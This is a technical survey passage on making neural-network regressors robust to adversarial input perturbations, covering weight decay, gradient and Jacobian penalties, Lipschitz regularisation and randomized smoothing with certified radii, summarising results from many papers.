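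A loose bound on the slope can fall without the slope itself falling. But in a ReLU network without biases, shrinking every weight by 10% multiplies the output by 0.9 for each layer, so with three layers every slope becomes 27% less steep. Every prediction also shrinks by 27%, which reduces accuracy. Weight decay would be more useful if it removed only the slopes that the data don't require. Theorists have worked out exactly which functions it favours in a network with one hidden layer.

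### One hidden layer and one input

Such a network adds up a number of hidden units, each of the form

a × max(0, wx + b)

where w is the unit's inner weight, a its outer weight and b its bias. Doubling w and b while halving a leaves the unit's output unchanged. Weight decay charges (λ/2) × (a² + w²) for the unit, and among all the equivalent versions this is smallest when |a| = |w|. The charge is then λ × |a| × |w|. Once training has reached a minimum, weight decay is therefore the same as a penalty of λ times

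the sum of |outer weight| × |inner weight| over the hidden units

In the earlier toy model f(x) = a × b × x, the weights 1 and 1 gave the same slope as 10 and 0.1, so the sum of squared weights is a poor guide to the slope of an arbitrary network. But training with weight decay pushes the network towards the weights that produce its function with the smallest sum of squares, and for those weights the sum is informative about the slope.

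At any input, the slope of the network is the sum of a × w over the units that are switched on there. It can't be larger than the sum of |a| × |w| over all the units, so the penalty bounds the slope everywhere, including far from the training data.

The penalty also acts as an absolute-value penalty on whole units, as the lasso does on weights, so it can remove some units entirely. In an image classifier trained with weight decay, Galloway and colleagues saw some unneeded filters in the first layer go to exactly zero. With several inputs, |w| becomes the Euclidean length of the unit's inner weights. Many small inner weights then add little to the penalty, as in ridge regression, but together they can still shift the output a lot under FGSM.

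The same function can come from many different networks, so a natural question is how small the penalty can be for a given function f. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that with one input and as many hidden units as needed, the smallest possible sum of |a| × |w| is the larger of two quantities:

- the total change of slope, ∫|f″(x)| dx, which adds up every bend in the function regardless of its direction
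- |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|, the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and the far right

This number is the representation cost of f. A single ReLU with slope 1 has a cost of 1, because its slope changes from 0 to 1. A straight line with slope 3 has no bends, but the slopes at its two ends add up to 6, so its cost is 6. If the line only has to be straight over the range of the data, one ReLU with slope 3 that switches on to the left of the data is enough, and the cost falls to 3.

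The representation cost is at least as large as the steepest slope and can be much larger. A zigzag with slopes of +0.1 and −0.1 and a hundred turns has a representation cost of about 20, which is higher than that of a straight line with slope 5. Weight decay on this network therefore mainly penalises bending, and it allows a steep trend that the data support.

Penalising changes in slope is useful because a regressor has to bend to fit noise. In the earlier example of 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. A regressor that runs straight from each noisy target to the next changes slope by about 20 at every training point, for a total penalty of about 1,900 before multiplying by the penalty weight λ. Fitting all the noise lowers the average squared error by 0.01. If the true function is a line with slope 1, exact interpolation therefore has a higher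 regularised loss than a straight line once λ exceeds about 0.000005. At λ = 0.001, which is 200 times larger, the best straight line still has a slope of 0.994. A wide range of penalty weights therefore rules out the exact fit while hardly affecting the trend.

The previous section also described a regressor that is accurate almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at each training point. If each spike extends 0.0001 to either side of its point, the regressor's cost is roughly 320,000, so even a tiny amount of weight decay favours straight lines between the targets over spikes. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the targets with straight lines has the lowest cost of any exact fit, given suitable slopes beyond the first and last points, though it is not always the only fit with that cost. When they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points with λ = 0.00001,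 the two networks learned different functions with the same lowest cost.

These results assume that the penalty does not apply to the hidden units' biases. Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising the biases too would substantially change the results.

### More than one input

With several inputs, a hidden unit bends the function along an infinite flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) shows that the weight decay penalty measures how much bending a function needs along all such boundaries. The formula uses the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. For d inputs, the penalty is roughly the total absolute size of the (d + 1)th derivative of this transform as the hyperplane moves along its perpendicular. With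 one input, this is again the total absolute size of the function's second derivative.

Narrow bumps still require a large weight penalty. Ongie and colleagues calculate that the penalty for a round bump of fixed height grows in proportion to 1/r as its radius r shrinks, in any number of dimensions. But a gentle slope no longer guarantees a small penalty. A very low pyramid on a flat plain has an infinite penalty with one hidden layer, because its creases end at the base, while those of a hidden unit never end. Ongie and colleagues also found a function of two inputs whose penalty is infinite with one hidden layer but small with two. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) extends the idea of this minimum penalty, called the representation cost, to deeper networks. The functions that weight decay favours therefore depend on the architecture, although a small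 penalty still implies a gentle slope.

Weight decay no longer guarantees a limit on the slope if part of the network is exempt from the penalty. Ongie and colleagues, for example, add an unpenalised linear term that connects the inputs directly to the output, because it gives a cleaner formula. This term can have a slope of any size without increasing the penalty, so a regressor with such a connection needs weight decay on that connection too.

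In a few cases, mathematicians can give an exact formula for the regressor with many inputs that fits its training data with the smallest weight decay penalty. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (Zeno, Manor and colleagues, 2025) studies denoisers, which are regressors that receive a noisy vector and predict the clean one. One of the clean training vectors is zero, and the others lie at right angles to each other. The denoiser must return the right clean vector for every input within a distance ρ of it. If a clean vector has length 1 and ρ = 0.1, the region around it is 0.8 away from the region around zero. The output must change by 1 across that gap, which requires a slope of at least 1/0.8 = 1.25. The denoiser with the smallest penalty has exactly this slope between the two regions, and its output doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to all the clean vectors.

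### Directions in which the data do not vary

Regressors trained without a penalty often respond to input changes whose effect can't be learned from the training data. Suppose that two of a machine's sensors always gave identical readings during training. The data show how the target depends on the sum of the readings but contain no information about the effect of their difference. An attacker who raises one reading and lowers the other by the same amount changes only the difference, so ideally the prediction shouldn't change.

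In an ordinary network it does move, because of the random starting weights. For one training example, the gradient of the squared error with respect to a hidden unit's inner weights is

2 × (f(x) − y) × a × x

if the unit is switched on, and zero otherwise. Every training step therefore changes the inner weights by a combination of training inputs. If all of these inputs have the same value for both sensors, each step changes both sensors' weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays exactly as it was at the start.

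Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how much slope this leaves. They studied classifiers with one hidden layer, training only the inner weights, but the argument about the gradient also applies to squared error. Suppose there are d inputs and the data do not vary in ℓ directions. If k of the m hidden units are switched on, the input gradient within the unused directions has, with high probability, a length between

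√(kℓ/(2md)) and √(2kℓ/(md))

With half the units on and half the directions unused, this is between 0.35 and 0.71, no matter how long the network trains. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, with enough unused directions, a single attack direction can change the classifier's prediction on every input from the data subspace, if the step is long enough for that input.

FGSM can exploit this slope easily when the unused directions are individual features. For example, a regressor might have 784 features, of which 392 were always zero during training. If the part of the gradient over those 392 features has a typical length of 0.5, their absolute slopes add up to about 7.9. FGSM at ε = 0.1 can then shift the prediction by about 0.79 by changing only these unused features.

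With weight decay, each training step first multiplies all the weights by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate, and then adds a combination of training inputs to them, as before. In the unused directions the multiplication is the only change, so after T steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T of the starting weights remains. The table shows the effect on the example when ηλ = 0.0001.

| Training steps | Starting weights that remain | Shift from the unused features |
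|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.29 |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 0.005 |

Removing these weights does not change predictions on inputs that resemble the training data. Here weight decay makes the regressor more robust without making it less accurate, whereas ridge in the earlier examples had to shrink useful weights along with harmful ones.

Weight decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink the weights in the unused directions to 37% of their initial size. Stopping early therefore has the opposite effect from weight decay here, although the two are closely related in linear regression. That relation assumes that the weights start at zero, so the unused directions have no weight to remove. Starting with smaller random weights is an alternative to weight decay, and Melamed and colleagues note that the two are equivalent in these directions.

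They tested smaller starting weights on three-layer classifiers, using PGD. One data set was random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and the other was handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights, PGD needed larger changes to succeed, both when it could change the input freely and when it had to leave the data subspace. When PGD had to stay within the subspace, smaller starting weights made almost no difference. They tested weight decay itself on 7 points in two dimensions and 25 points in three, where it moved the decision boundary further from the data in the unused direction.

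Real data rarely have directions with no variation. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and 216 directions do so for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The data still vary a little in the remaining directions, so training adjusts the weights there, but slowly. Those weights therefore reflect a balance between weight decay and the fit to the data, as they do in ridge regression in directions with small variance.

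### A proof for networks trained on squared error

*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves that weight decay limits a network's slope in a regression problem. The network must reconstruct a signal of d numbers from m measurements, where m is smaller than d. This is possible because all the signals lie in an unknown subspace with s dimensions. The network has several layers but no ReLU, so it computes a linear function, but weight decay still applies to each layer separately.

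Training has two phases. First, the training error falls quickly to a level proportional to λ. Weight decay then shrinks the network's response to measurements that no signal in the subspace could produce, which takes much longer, on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. By the end, this response is smaller than a negative power of the network's width, and the training error has stayed low.

Laus and colleagues then consider noise with standard deviation σ in the measurements. Leaving out constant factors, the noise adds an error of about σ√s to the reconstruction of a network trained with weight decay. Without weight decay, the error is at least of order

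σ × (√(d(m − s)/m) − √s)

For signals of 200 numbers, 100 measurements and a subspace of 5 dimensions, the two expressions come to 2.2σ and 11.5σ. The noise is random, but the theorem limits the largest possible response in the unwanted directions, so it also covers an ℓ2 attack within them.

One experiment varied λ for a three-layer network with 32 measurements and signals of 64 numbers in a 4-dimensional subspace. A larger λ removed the unwanted response sooner but left a larger error on the training data, about 10λ relative to the size of the signals. Halving λ therefore halves this error, but removing the unwanted response then takes about twice as many training steps. In another experiment, deeper networks lost the unwanted response faster than shallow ones at the same λ. The theorem does not cover networks with ReLU, but in a test with signals from three different subspaces, weight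 decay also made a ReLU network more robust to noise.

### Weight decay and attacks on classifiers

Most experiments that attack networks trained with different amounts of weight decay use classifiers. In the logistic regression experiment on handwritten 3s and 7s described earlier, Galloway and colleagues started from random weights. In another run, they started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and trained with a penalty of 0.05. The same attack produced an error of 59%, compared with 99% without a penalty, and the error on unaltered images was again about 4%.

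Not all of that improvement comes from the penalty. The special starting weights alone had reduced the error under attack by 39 percentage points, with a clean error of 5.2%. Galloway and colleagues say training from scratch with weight decay eventually leads to roughly the same weights, but the run from random starting weights better isolates the penalty's effect.

Weight decay also tends to make small neural networks more robust. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) compares two versions of LeNet, an early convolutional network, on handwritten digits. The version with a weight decay of 0.1 had much smaller weights than the one with 0.0001, and an attacker needed larger changes to fool it. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) used FGSM and another gradient attack, at a range of strengths, on fully connected networks that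 classify CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained with a squared-weight penalty were generally the most robust. The paper tests only one penalty weight, which it doesn't state, so it can't show how robustness changes as λ grows.

Franke and colleagues merged trained networks by averaging their weights, which also made the weights smaller. As they merged more networks, the sum of the layers' weight norms and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant both fell. The merged networks were less accurate than the originals under attacks weaker than about ε = 0.01 and more accurate under stronger ones. The curves cross as they do for ridge regression, although here the smaller weights came from averaging instead of a penalty.

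It is less clear whether weight decay makes the attack curve less steep or only shifts it. Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty of 0.001. Under PGD, the penalty usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for ε below 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The two curves had similar slopes in this range. Beyond it, the network without a penalty did better, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) reports that accuracy declined more gradually with weight decay when a four-layer classifier with a penalty of 0.01 was tested under the iterative attack BIM.

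More weight decay is not always better. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tests values from 0 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on attacked images. Accuracy under attack was highest at 0.0005 and 5.06 percentage points lower without weight decay. Adversarial training is already a strong defence, so these results show what weight decay adds to it, not what weight decay can do alone.

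The clearest negative result is in *Volumization as a Natural Generalization of Weight Decay* (2020), which tests a competing method. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, a two-layer network for handwritten digits was about as vulnerable with weight decay as without it. Weight decay made ResNet18, a deeper network, more vulnerable on CIFAR-10. Networks of this type usually contain normalisation layers, which can cancel the effect of smaller weights.

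Some effects of weight decay on classifiers should carry over to regressors. Galloway and colleagues explain that a large penalty in logistic regression keeps the weights so small that even correctly classified examples continue to influence training. The weights then point roughly from the average of one class to the average of the other, instead of depending on the few examples that are hardest to separate. Ridge regression with a large λ behaves similarly, because its weights become proportional to each feature's covariance with the target. But shrinking the weights also changes a regressor's predictions, so its error on unperturbed inputs may rise sooner than a classifier's as the penalty grows.

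### Weight decay and attacks on regressors

There is little direct evidence for regressors. Laus and colleagues use squared error and vary λ, but their networks are linear and the disturbance is random noise. Their results confirm that weight decay removes the response to unused directions, but do not show how the FGSM attack curve of a nonlinear regressor changes as λ increases.

*Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022) comes closer to such a test. Its networks represent shapes by computing a number for each point in space. Networks trained with weight decay had larger input gradients, both on average and at the steepest training point, than a network trained with a penalty on a bound on its Lipschitz constant. They were also less robust to attack. The experiment compares two penalties, so it doesn't show how much weight decay helps relative to no penalty.

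Measuring slope without an attack can fill part of the gap. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) trains networks on standard regression functions and bounds the Lipschitz constant from below by the largest input gradient among 6,000 sampled points and from above by the product of the layers' norms. The experiments vary how fast the learning rate falls during training, but the same measurements would also work in experiments that vary λ.

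Khromov and Singh also track the average length of the input gradient over the training set, which they equate with geometric complexity, a measure from Dherin and colleagues (2022). For a regressor with one output, the average length on test data determines how fast the mean absolute error initially rises under an ℓ2 attack, just as the average of ‖g‖₁ does under FGSM. The average length is therefore more relevant than the Lipschitz constant to weak attacks.

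In Khromov and Singh's experiments without explicit regularisation, the steepest slope at any training point rose 63-fold during training in a classifier with 256 hidden units per layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536. They saw similar growth with squared error, so weight decay has room to reduce slopes in regression too. Slope measurements can't show how much of this steepness the data require without the error on unperturbed inputs.

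The effect of weight decay also depends on what the network is trained to predict. *Machine Learning and System Identification for Estimation in Physical Systems* (2019) discusses networks that predict the next state of a physical system from its current state x. Such a network can output the next state directly, or output only the change, which is then added to x. Weight decay pulls the slope of the network's output towards zero either way. A direct prediction therefore becomes less sensitive to x. When the network outputs only the change, the slope of the full prediction moves towards 1, because x is added unchanged. If a small error in the current state persists into the next one, a slope near 1 is correct, and a direct network with strong weight decay would look more robust only because it responds too little to x.

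## Penalising sensitivity directly

Weight decay changes a network's slopes only indirectly, by shrinking its weights. A more direct way to make a regressor less sensitive is to add a penalty to the training objective for how much its output changes with its input. Any two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same penalty. For example, the model f(x) = a × b × x has the same penalty with weights of 1 and 1 as with 10 and 0.1.

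### From the attack formula to a penalty

To first order, an ℓ∞ attack of strength ε raises the absolute error at an input from |e| to |e| + ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. Squaring this gives

e² + 2ε|e|‖g‖₁ + ε²‖g‖₁²

The two extra terms lead to two different penalties. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is 2e × g, so the middle term equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of that gradient's components. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) traces penalties on the loss gradient to Drucker and Le Cun's "double backpropagation" of the early 1990s, which used squared error. One backward pass computes the gradient, and a second computes how its size depends on the weights.

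The last term depends only on the function's slope. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) penalise such slopes in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, using the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a regressor with one output, this table is the input gradient.

With squared error, the choice between the two penalties matters a lot. Suppose the error at some training input is 0.1 and ‖g‖₁ is 10. An attack with ε = 0.1 shifts the prediction by 1 and raises the squared error from 0.01 to 1.21. The loss-gradient term accounts for 0.2 of this increase and the slope term for the other 1. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, point out that a large model gradient can go unnoticed in this way when the loss is small. A network can therefore reduce a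 loss-gradient penalty by fitting its training targets more closely, including their noise, without becoming flatter.

Wu and Li also derive a slope penalty for each type of attack. They assume that the loss changes by at most L times the change in the prediction, which holds with L = 1 for the absolute error. To first order, the loss under an ℓ∞ attack is then at most the clean loss plus εL‖g‖₁. For ℓ2 attacks they penalise ‖g‖₂² instead. As in linear regression, the right penalty uses the dual of the norm that bounds the attack.

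*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) uses the squared Euclidean length for all attacks because it takes less computation when a network has many outputs. It runs one backward pass for a random combination of outputs instead of one for every output, which made training take about 1.3 times as long for a small digit classifier. A regressor with one output doesn't need this shortcut.

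### How the gradient penalty differs from weight decay

For a linear regressor, penalising ‖g‖₂² is ridge regression, because the gradient is the weight vector. In a nonlinear network, the gradient penalty and weight decay can rank functions in opposite orders. With one hidden layer, the zigzag described earlier, which has slopes of ±0.1 and a hundred turns, has a higher weight decay penalty than a straight line with slope 5. But the gradient penalty favours the zigzag, because its average squared slope is only 0.01, compared with 25 for the line.

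Hoffman and colleagues measured how much each method reduces the input sensitivity of a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. For each method, the table gives the classifier's accuracy on clean test images and the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

| Training | Jacobian length | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 32.9 | 98.9% |
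| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0% |

Weight decay made the network about seven times less steep, and the Jacobian penalty made it thirty times less steep. The weight decay result is direct evidence for the weak step in the usual explanation of why weight decay helps. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight decay, since Hoffman and colleagues took its strength from standard implementations but tuned the Jacobian penalty partly for robustness to random noise. Also, a regressor, unlike a classifier, could become thirty times flatter with so little loss of accuracy only if almost all of its slope were unnecessary.

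The gradient penalty also measures slopes only at the training inputs, so unlike weight decay, it can miss steep slopes between them. Suppose there are 100 inputs spaced 0.01 apart and the true slope is 1. A staircase that is flat for 0.002 on either side of each input and climbs in between fits the data perfectly, with a gradient penalty of zero. With one hidden layer, the staircase's many bends would give it a weight decay penalty of about 330, compared with 1 for a straight line over the same range. The two penalties can therefore complement each other.

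Jakubovitz and Giryes justify their penalty with the mean value theorem, which bounds the change in output using the slope at some point between the original input and the attacked one. That point may not be close to a training input, so the penalty may reduce the slope less there. The effect was mild in their measurements on a digit classifier, where the Jacobian penalty reduced the average slope by a factor of 4.4 at the original images (from 0.14 to 0.0315) but only 3.4 at attacked images (from 0.188 to 0.055).

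*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises the change in the final prediction along directions in which the network is sensitive. This takes one forward and one backward pass, avoiding double backpropagation. However, these directions describe the network only close to the input, whereas PGD can follow the function further away.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that classifiers trained with a loss-gradient penalty resisted FGSM inputs made for other models. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 sometimes worked slightly better against attacks up to that strength, but the gradient penalty generally worked better against stronger ones. The penalised classifiers still seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

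### A penalty that leaves room for real change

Nguyen and Raff argue that gradient penalties suit classifiers better than regressors, whose correct output usually changes a little with the input. A gradient penalty keeps pushing for a flatter function even when the regressor is already flatter than the truth. Their stability penalty tries to avoid this by estimating from the training data how much change is reasonable. For each training input, it works as follows:

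1. Find the nearest other training input, and note its distance and the difference between the two targets.
2. Draw 100 random points around the input, within a fixed multiple of that distance.
3. Compute how far the prediction at each random point is from the prediction at the original input.
4. Set any change no larger than the target difference to zero, then square the changes and average them.

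Training adds λ times this average to the squared error. If the neighbour's target differs by 2, a change of 1.9 in the prediction contributes nothing, but a change of 2.1 contributes 4.41, because the penalty squares the whole change, not just the excess over 2.

Without the allowance in the last step, this would be close to a gradient penalty. If each feature moves by a random amount between −r and r, the average squared change in the prediction is about (r²/3) × ‖g‖₂². For a linear regressor, penalising this change is ridge regression again. For a network, the random points also cover the area around each training input, so the method penalises a staircase if its steep parts lie in that area. It also avoids double backpropagation.

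But random points seldom lie in the worst direction. With 384 equally important features, FGSM shifts the prediction about 34 times as far as a typical random change of the same maximum size. Nguyen and Raff concede that their samples may not adequately cover the region of harmful inputs. The allowance also depends on noise. In the earlier example of 100 inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, noise alone makes neighbouring targets differ by about 0.11, so the penalty would ignore changes of roughly that size, but it would make no allowance for two neighbours that happen to have equal targets.

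### An early test on regressors

Nguyen and Raff tested the penalty on six regression tasks from five data sets in the public UCI repository. The tasks were to predict house prices in Boston, the number of murders in a community, the position of a CT scan slice along the body, a risk score for software, the decay of a ship's compressor, and the decay of its turbine. Each network had one hidden layer as wide as its input. Nguyen and Raff attacked the networks with FGSM and ten-step PGD at ε = 0.1 on normalised features.

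The gradient penalty in the comparison penalised the gradient of the loss. A random search set the strength of each penalty, and the reported models were tuned for low error under PGD. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test inputs and under FGSM, averaged over six training runs.

| Task | No defence | Gradient penalty | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 14.7 → 48.3 | 13.2 → 36.9 | 14.8 → 24.8 |
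| Murders | 1,840 → 2,010 | 1,760 → 1,910 | 252 → 286 |
| CT slices | 94 → 516 | 102 → 371 | 145 → 317 |
| Malware | 0.067 → 0.278 | 0.072 → 0.169 | 0.062 → 0.217 |
| Ship's compressor | 0.00034 → 0.0172 | 0.00036 → 0.0141 | 0.00031 → 0.0116 |
| Ship's turbine | 0.00014 → 0.0132 | 0.00015 → 0.0132 | 0.00016 → 0.0126 |

The stability penalty worked best on Boston housing, where it halved the error under attack and left the clean error almost unchanged. On CT slices it reduced the attacked error by 39% but raised the clean error by 54%, so the better choice between training with and without the penalty depends on the attack strength. If the root mean squared error rose linearly between the clean and attacked measurements, the two models would have equal error at about ε = 0.03.

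The sevenfold improvement on the murder data has little to do with attacks, since the clean error fell just as much. The undefended network had evidently fitted the data badly. Another method in the comparison, the Pseudo-Huber loss, gives less weight to large errors than squared error does. It reduced the clean error to 295 and the FGSM error to 353 without penalising sensitivity. Nguyen and Raff take this as a sign that outliers can make a model more vulnerable.

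On the turbine task, the gradient penalty gave no improvement, and the stability penalty's 5% improvement was much smaller than the variation between training runs. With either penalty, FGSM still raised the squared error roughly 80-fold or more.

The gradient penalty did best on malware, but only at a strength of 2.9, which is 29 times the value the first-order formula gives (the attack strength, 0.1). This network's error was also slightly lower under ten-step PGD (0.157) than under one-step FGSM (0.169). That may mean its gradients are unreliable, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. The malware networks end in a sigmoid, which squeezes the output between 0 and 1 and is almost flat near either end, so their gradients can nearly vanish.

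Nguyen and Raff also combined the Pseudo-Huber loss with both penalties. On CT slices the combination did better under attack than any single method, with an FGSM error of 266 and a clean error of 130. On malware the error rose only from 0.181 to 0.193 under attack, but the clean error was nearly three times that of the undefended network, which suggests that the function had become too flat.

In every task except malware, the error under PGD was less than 2% higher than under FGSM. These small networks were apparently close to linear within 0.1 of the test inputs, so FGSM's single step was nearly as effective as PGD's ten. On malware, PGD caused 16% more error than FGSM in the undefended network.

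The stability penalty had the lowest attacked error on five of the six tasks, which Nguyen and Raff take as support for leaving some change unpenalised. But the two penalties also differ in that one uses the loss gradient at a point and the other uses changes in the prediction over a region. Testing the stability penalty without the allowance would have isolated the allowance's effect, but they did not report such a test. They also did not vary weight decay and tested only one attack strength, so the study can't show whether either penalty beats a well-chosen amount of weight decay.

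### Penalising the steepest slope

Another option is to penalise the Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope everywhere instead of only near the training inputs. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, use an upper bound K that is tighter than the product of the layers' norms and comes from semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. For a network with one hidden layer, they minimise

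½ × (sum of squared errors) + β × K²

The bound K applies to input changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The comparison networks are trained with an ℓ2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, in place of K².

This problem has many local minima, so Yin and Lesage-Landry start from a network trained with another method. They record which hidden units are switched on for each training example, and fix this pattern and the sizes of the outer weights. They then alternate between two convex problems, one that tightens the bound and one that finds the best inner weights, and neither step can raise the objective.

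The experiments used regressors with 100 hidden units, four UCI data sets (machine, servo, solar and wine) and one synthetic data set. The starting networks came from ordinary training with an ℓ2 penalty, adversarial training with PGD, or an older method for Lipschitz-penalised training called ADMM. Ten trials of each combination measured the error under PGD at strengths of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

The new method alone had the lowest median error at every strength in 8 of the 15 combinations of data set and starting network:

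| Data set | Starting networks for which it was best at every strength | Others |
|---|---|---|
| machine | ℓ2, PGD, ADMM | none |
| solar | PGD, ADMM | ℓ2 |
| wine | ℓ2, ADMM | PGD |
| servo | ℓ2 | PGD, ADMM |
| rastrigin (synthetic) | none | ℓ2, PGD, ADMM |

In those eight cases, the Lipschitz penalty improved robustness without the usual loss of clean accuracy relative to the alternatives. The penalty may have failed on rastrigin because this function is a bowl covered in regular ripples. A regressor has to be steep in many places to follow it, and a penalty on the steepest slope discourages this. Yin and Lesage-Landry compare training methods but do not report how the results change with the penalty weight.

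In a second experiment, on weight decay itself, Yin and Lesage-Landry took networks trained by ordinary gradient methods with a fixed ℓ2 penalty and solved the convex version of the same problem. The regularised objective fell on average by 24% on the servo data set and 10% on machine, but by less than 4% on each of the other three. Theories about which functions weight decay favours usually assume that training reaches the minimum, but on some data sets it evidently stops well short.

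FGSM alone can be a poor guide for choosing between Lipschitz-penalised models. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares two types of classifier on a set of photographs. One was clearly more accurate under FGSM from about ε = 0.016 upwards, but the other was more accurate under PGD wherever accuracy was still substantial.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing makes a trained regressor less sensitive without changing its weights. To predict at x, it adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original regressor f on each noisy copy and averages the outputs:

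g(x) = average of f(x + noise)

The noise is usually normal with the same standard deviation σ for every feature. Averaging over it flattens narrow peaks and dips most. With σ = 0.1, it turns sin(10x) into about 0.61 × sin(10x), which lowers the steepest slope from 10 to 6.1. With σ = 0.2, the slope falls to 1.4. The spiky interpolator from the section on noise changes much more. With σ = 0.01, a spike of height 0.1 that extends 0.0001 to either side shrinks to a bump of height 0.0004.

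Smoothing does not change a straight line, because upward and downward noise cancel. It therefore gives a linear regressor no protection, whereas ridge regression would reduce the slope. Smoothing removes bends but keeps trends, somewhat as weight decay does in a network with one hidden layer. If the bends are real, as they might be in the sine wave, removing them reduces accuracy.

Training with noise of variance σ² added to the inputs acts as a penalty on the gradient g. If the function is nearly linear around a training input, the noise raises the expected squared error there by about σ²‖g‖₂². Training therefore reduces the slope even where the function is a straight line.

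Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested smoothing on two networks that predict where a vehicle will go next. An attacker altered the vehicle's past movements by up to 1 metre, keeping to paths a real vehicle could drive. Smoothing averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies of the input, with noise added either to the recorded positions or to the steering and acceleration that produced them. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, before and after smoothing with the least noise they tried.

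| Network and data | Noise in | Clean error | Error under 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, driving simulator | controls | 1.17 → 1.16 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | controls | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | positions | 0.54 → 1.50 | 0.75 → 1.64 |
| Trajectron++, driving simulator | positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | positions | 0.12 → 0.34 | 6.34 → 2.71 |

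With noise in the controls, ADAPT became more robust without losing clean accuracy. With noise in the positions, its error on the roundabout data rose by 0.14 metres under attack instead of 0.21, but was more than twice as high both with and without the attack. On the same data, Trajectron++ performed much better under attack, but its clean error tripled. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces clean accuracy at most slightly, which doesn't fit these last two results.

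An attack on a smoothed regressor should average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, much as it should average over dropout masks when dropout is used during prediction. The paper does not state whether its attack did so.

### What a certificate guarantees

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) defines a certificate for a smoothed regressor g as a radius R such that no input change of Euclidean length up to R can move the prediction by more than a chosen tolerance τ. The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including those not yet invented. It doesn't show that the prediction is correct, since a regressor that always predicts the same value has an unlimited radius.

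Smoothing became popular as a way to certify classifiers' robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee against ℓ2 attacks, based on how often the classifier predicts each label on noisy copies of the input. A regressor outputs numbers rather than labels, so it needs a different argument.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, note that if every output lies between known limits, the average of the noisy predictions can change only so much when the input moves. This bound is loose because it allows for rare extreme outputs. If outputs can range from 0 to 100, the average is 50 and the attacker can move the input by half the noise level σ, the guaranteed range is 31 to 69, even when nearly all the noisy predictions are close to 50.

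Chiang and colleagues therefore replace the average with the median. For the same attacker, the median must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy predictions at the original input. If those predictions are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the guaranteed range is 49 to 51. This works without limits on the output, because a few extreme predictions barely affect the median.

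*RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) instead certifies the probability that a prediction on a noisy input is acceptably close to the target. Suppose 99% of these predictions are acceptable and the user requires at least 90%. With σ = 0.25, the requirement still holds after any input change of length up to 0.26. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that discards the most extreme predictions before averaging.

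Zhang and Frank get larger radii by also measuring the smoothed function's gradient. Their simplest certificate uses only the variance C of the noisy predictions:

R = σ × √(log(1 + τ²/C))

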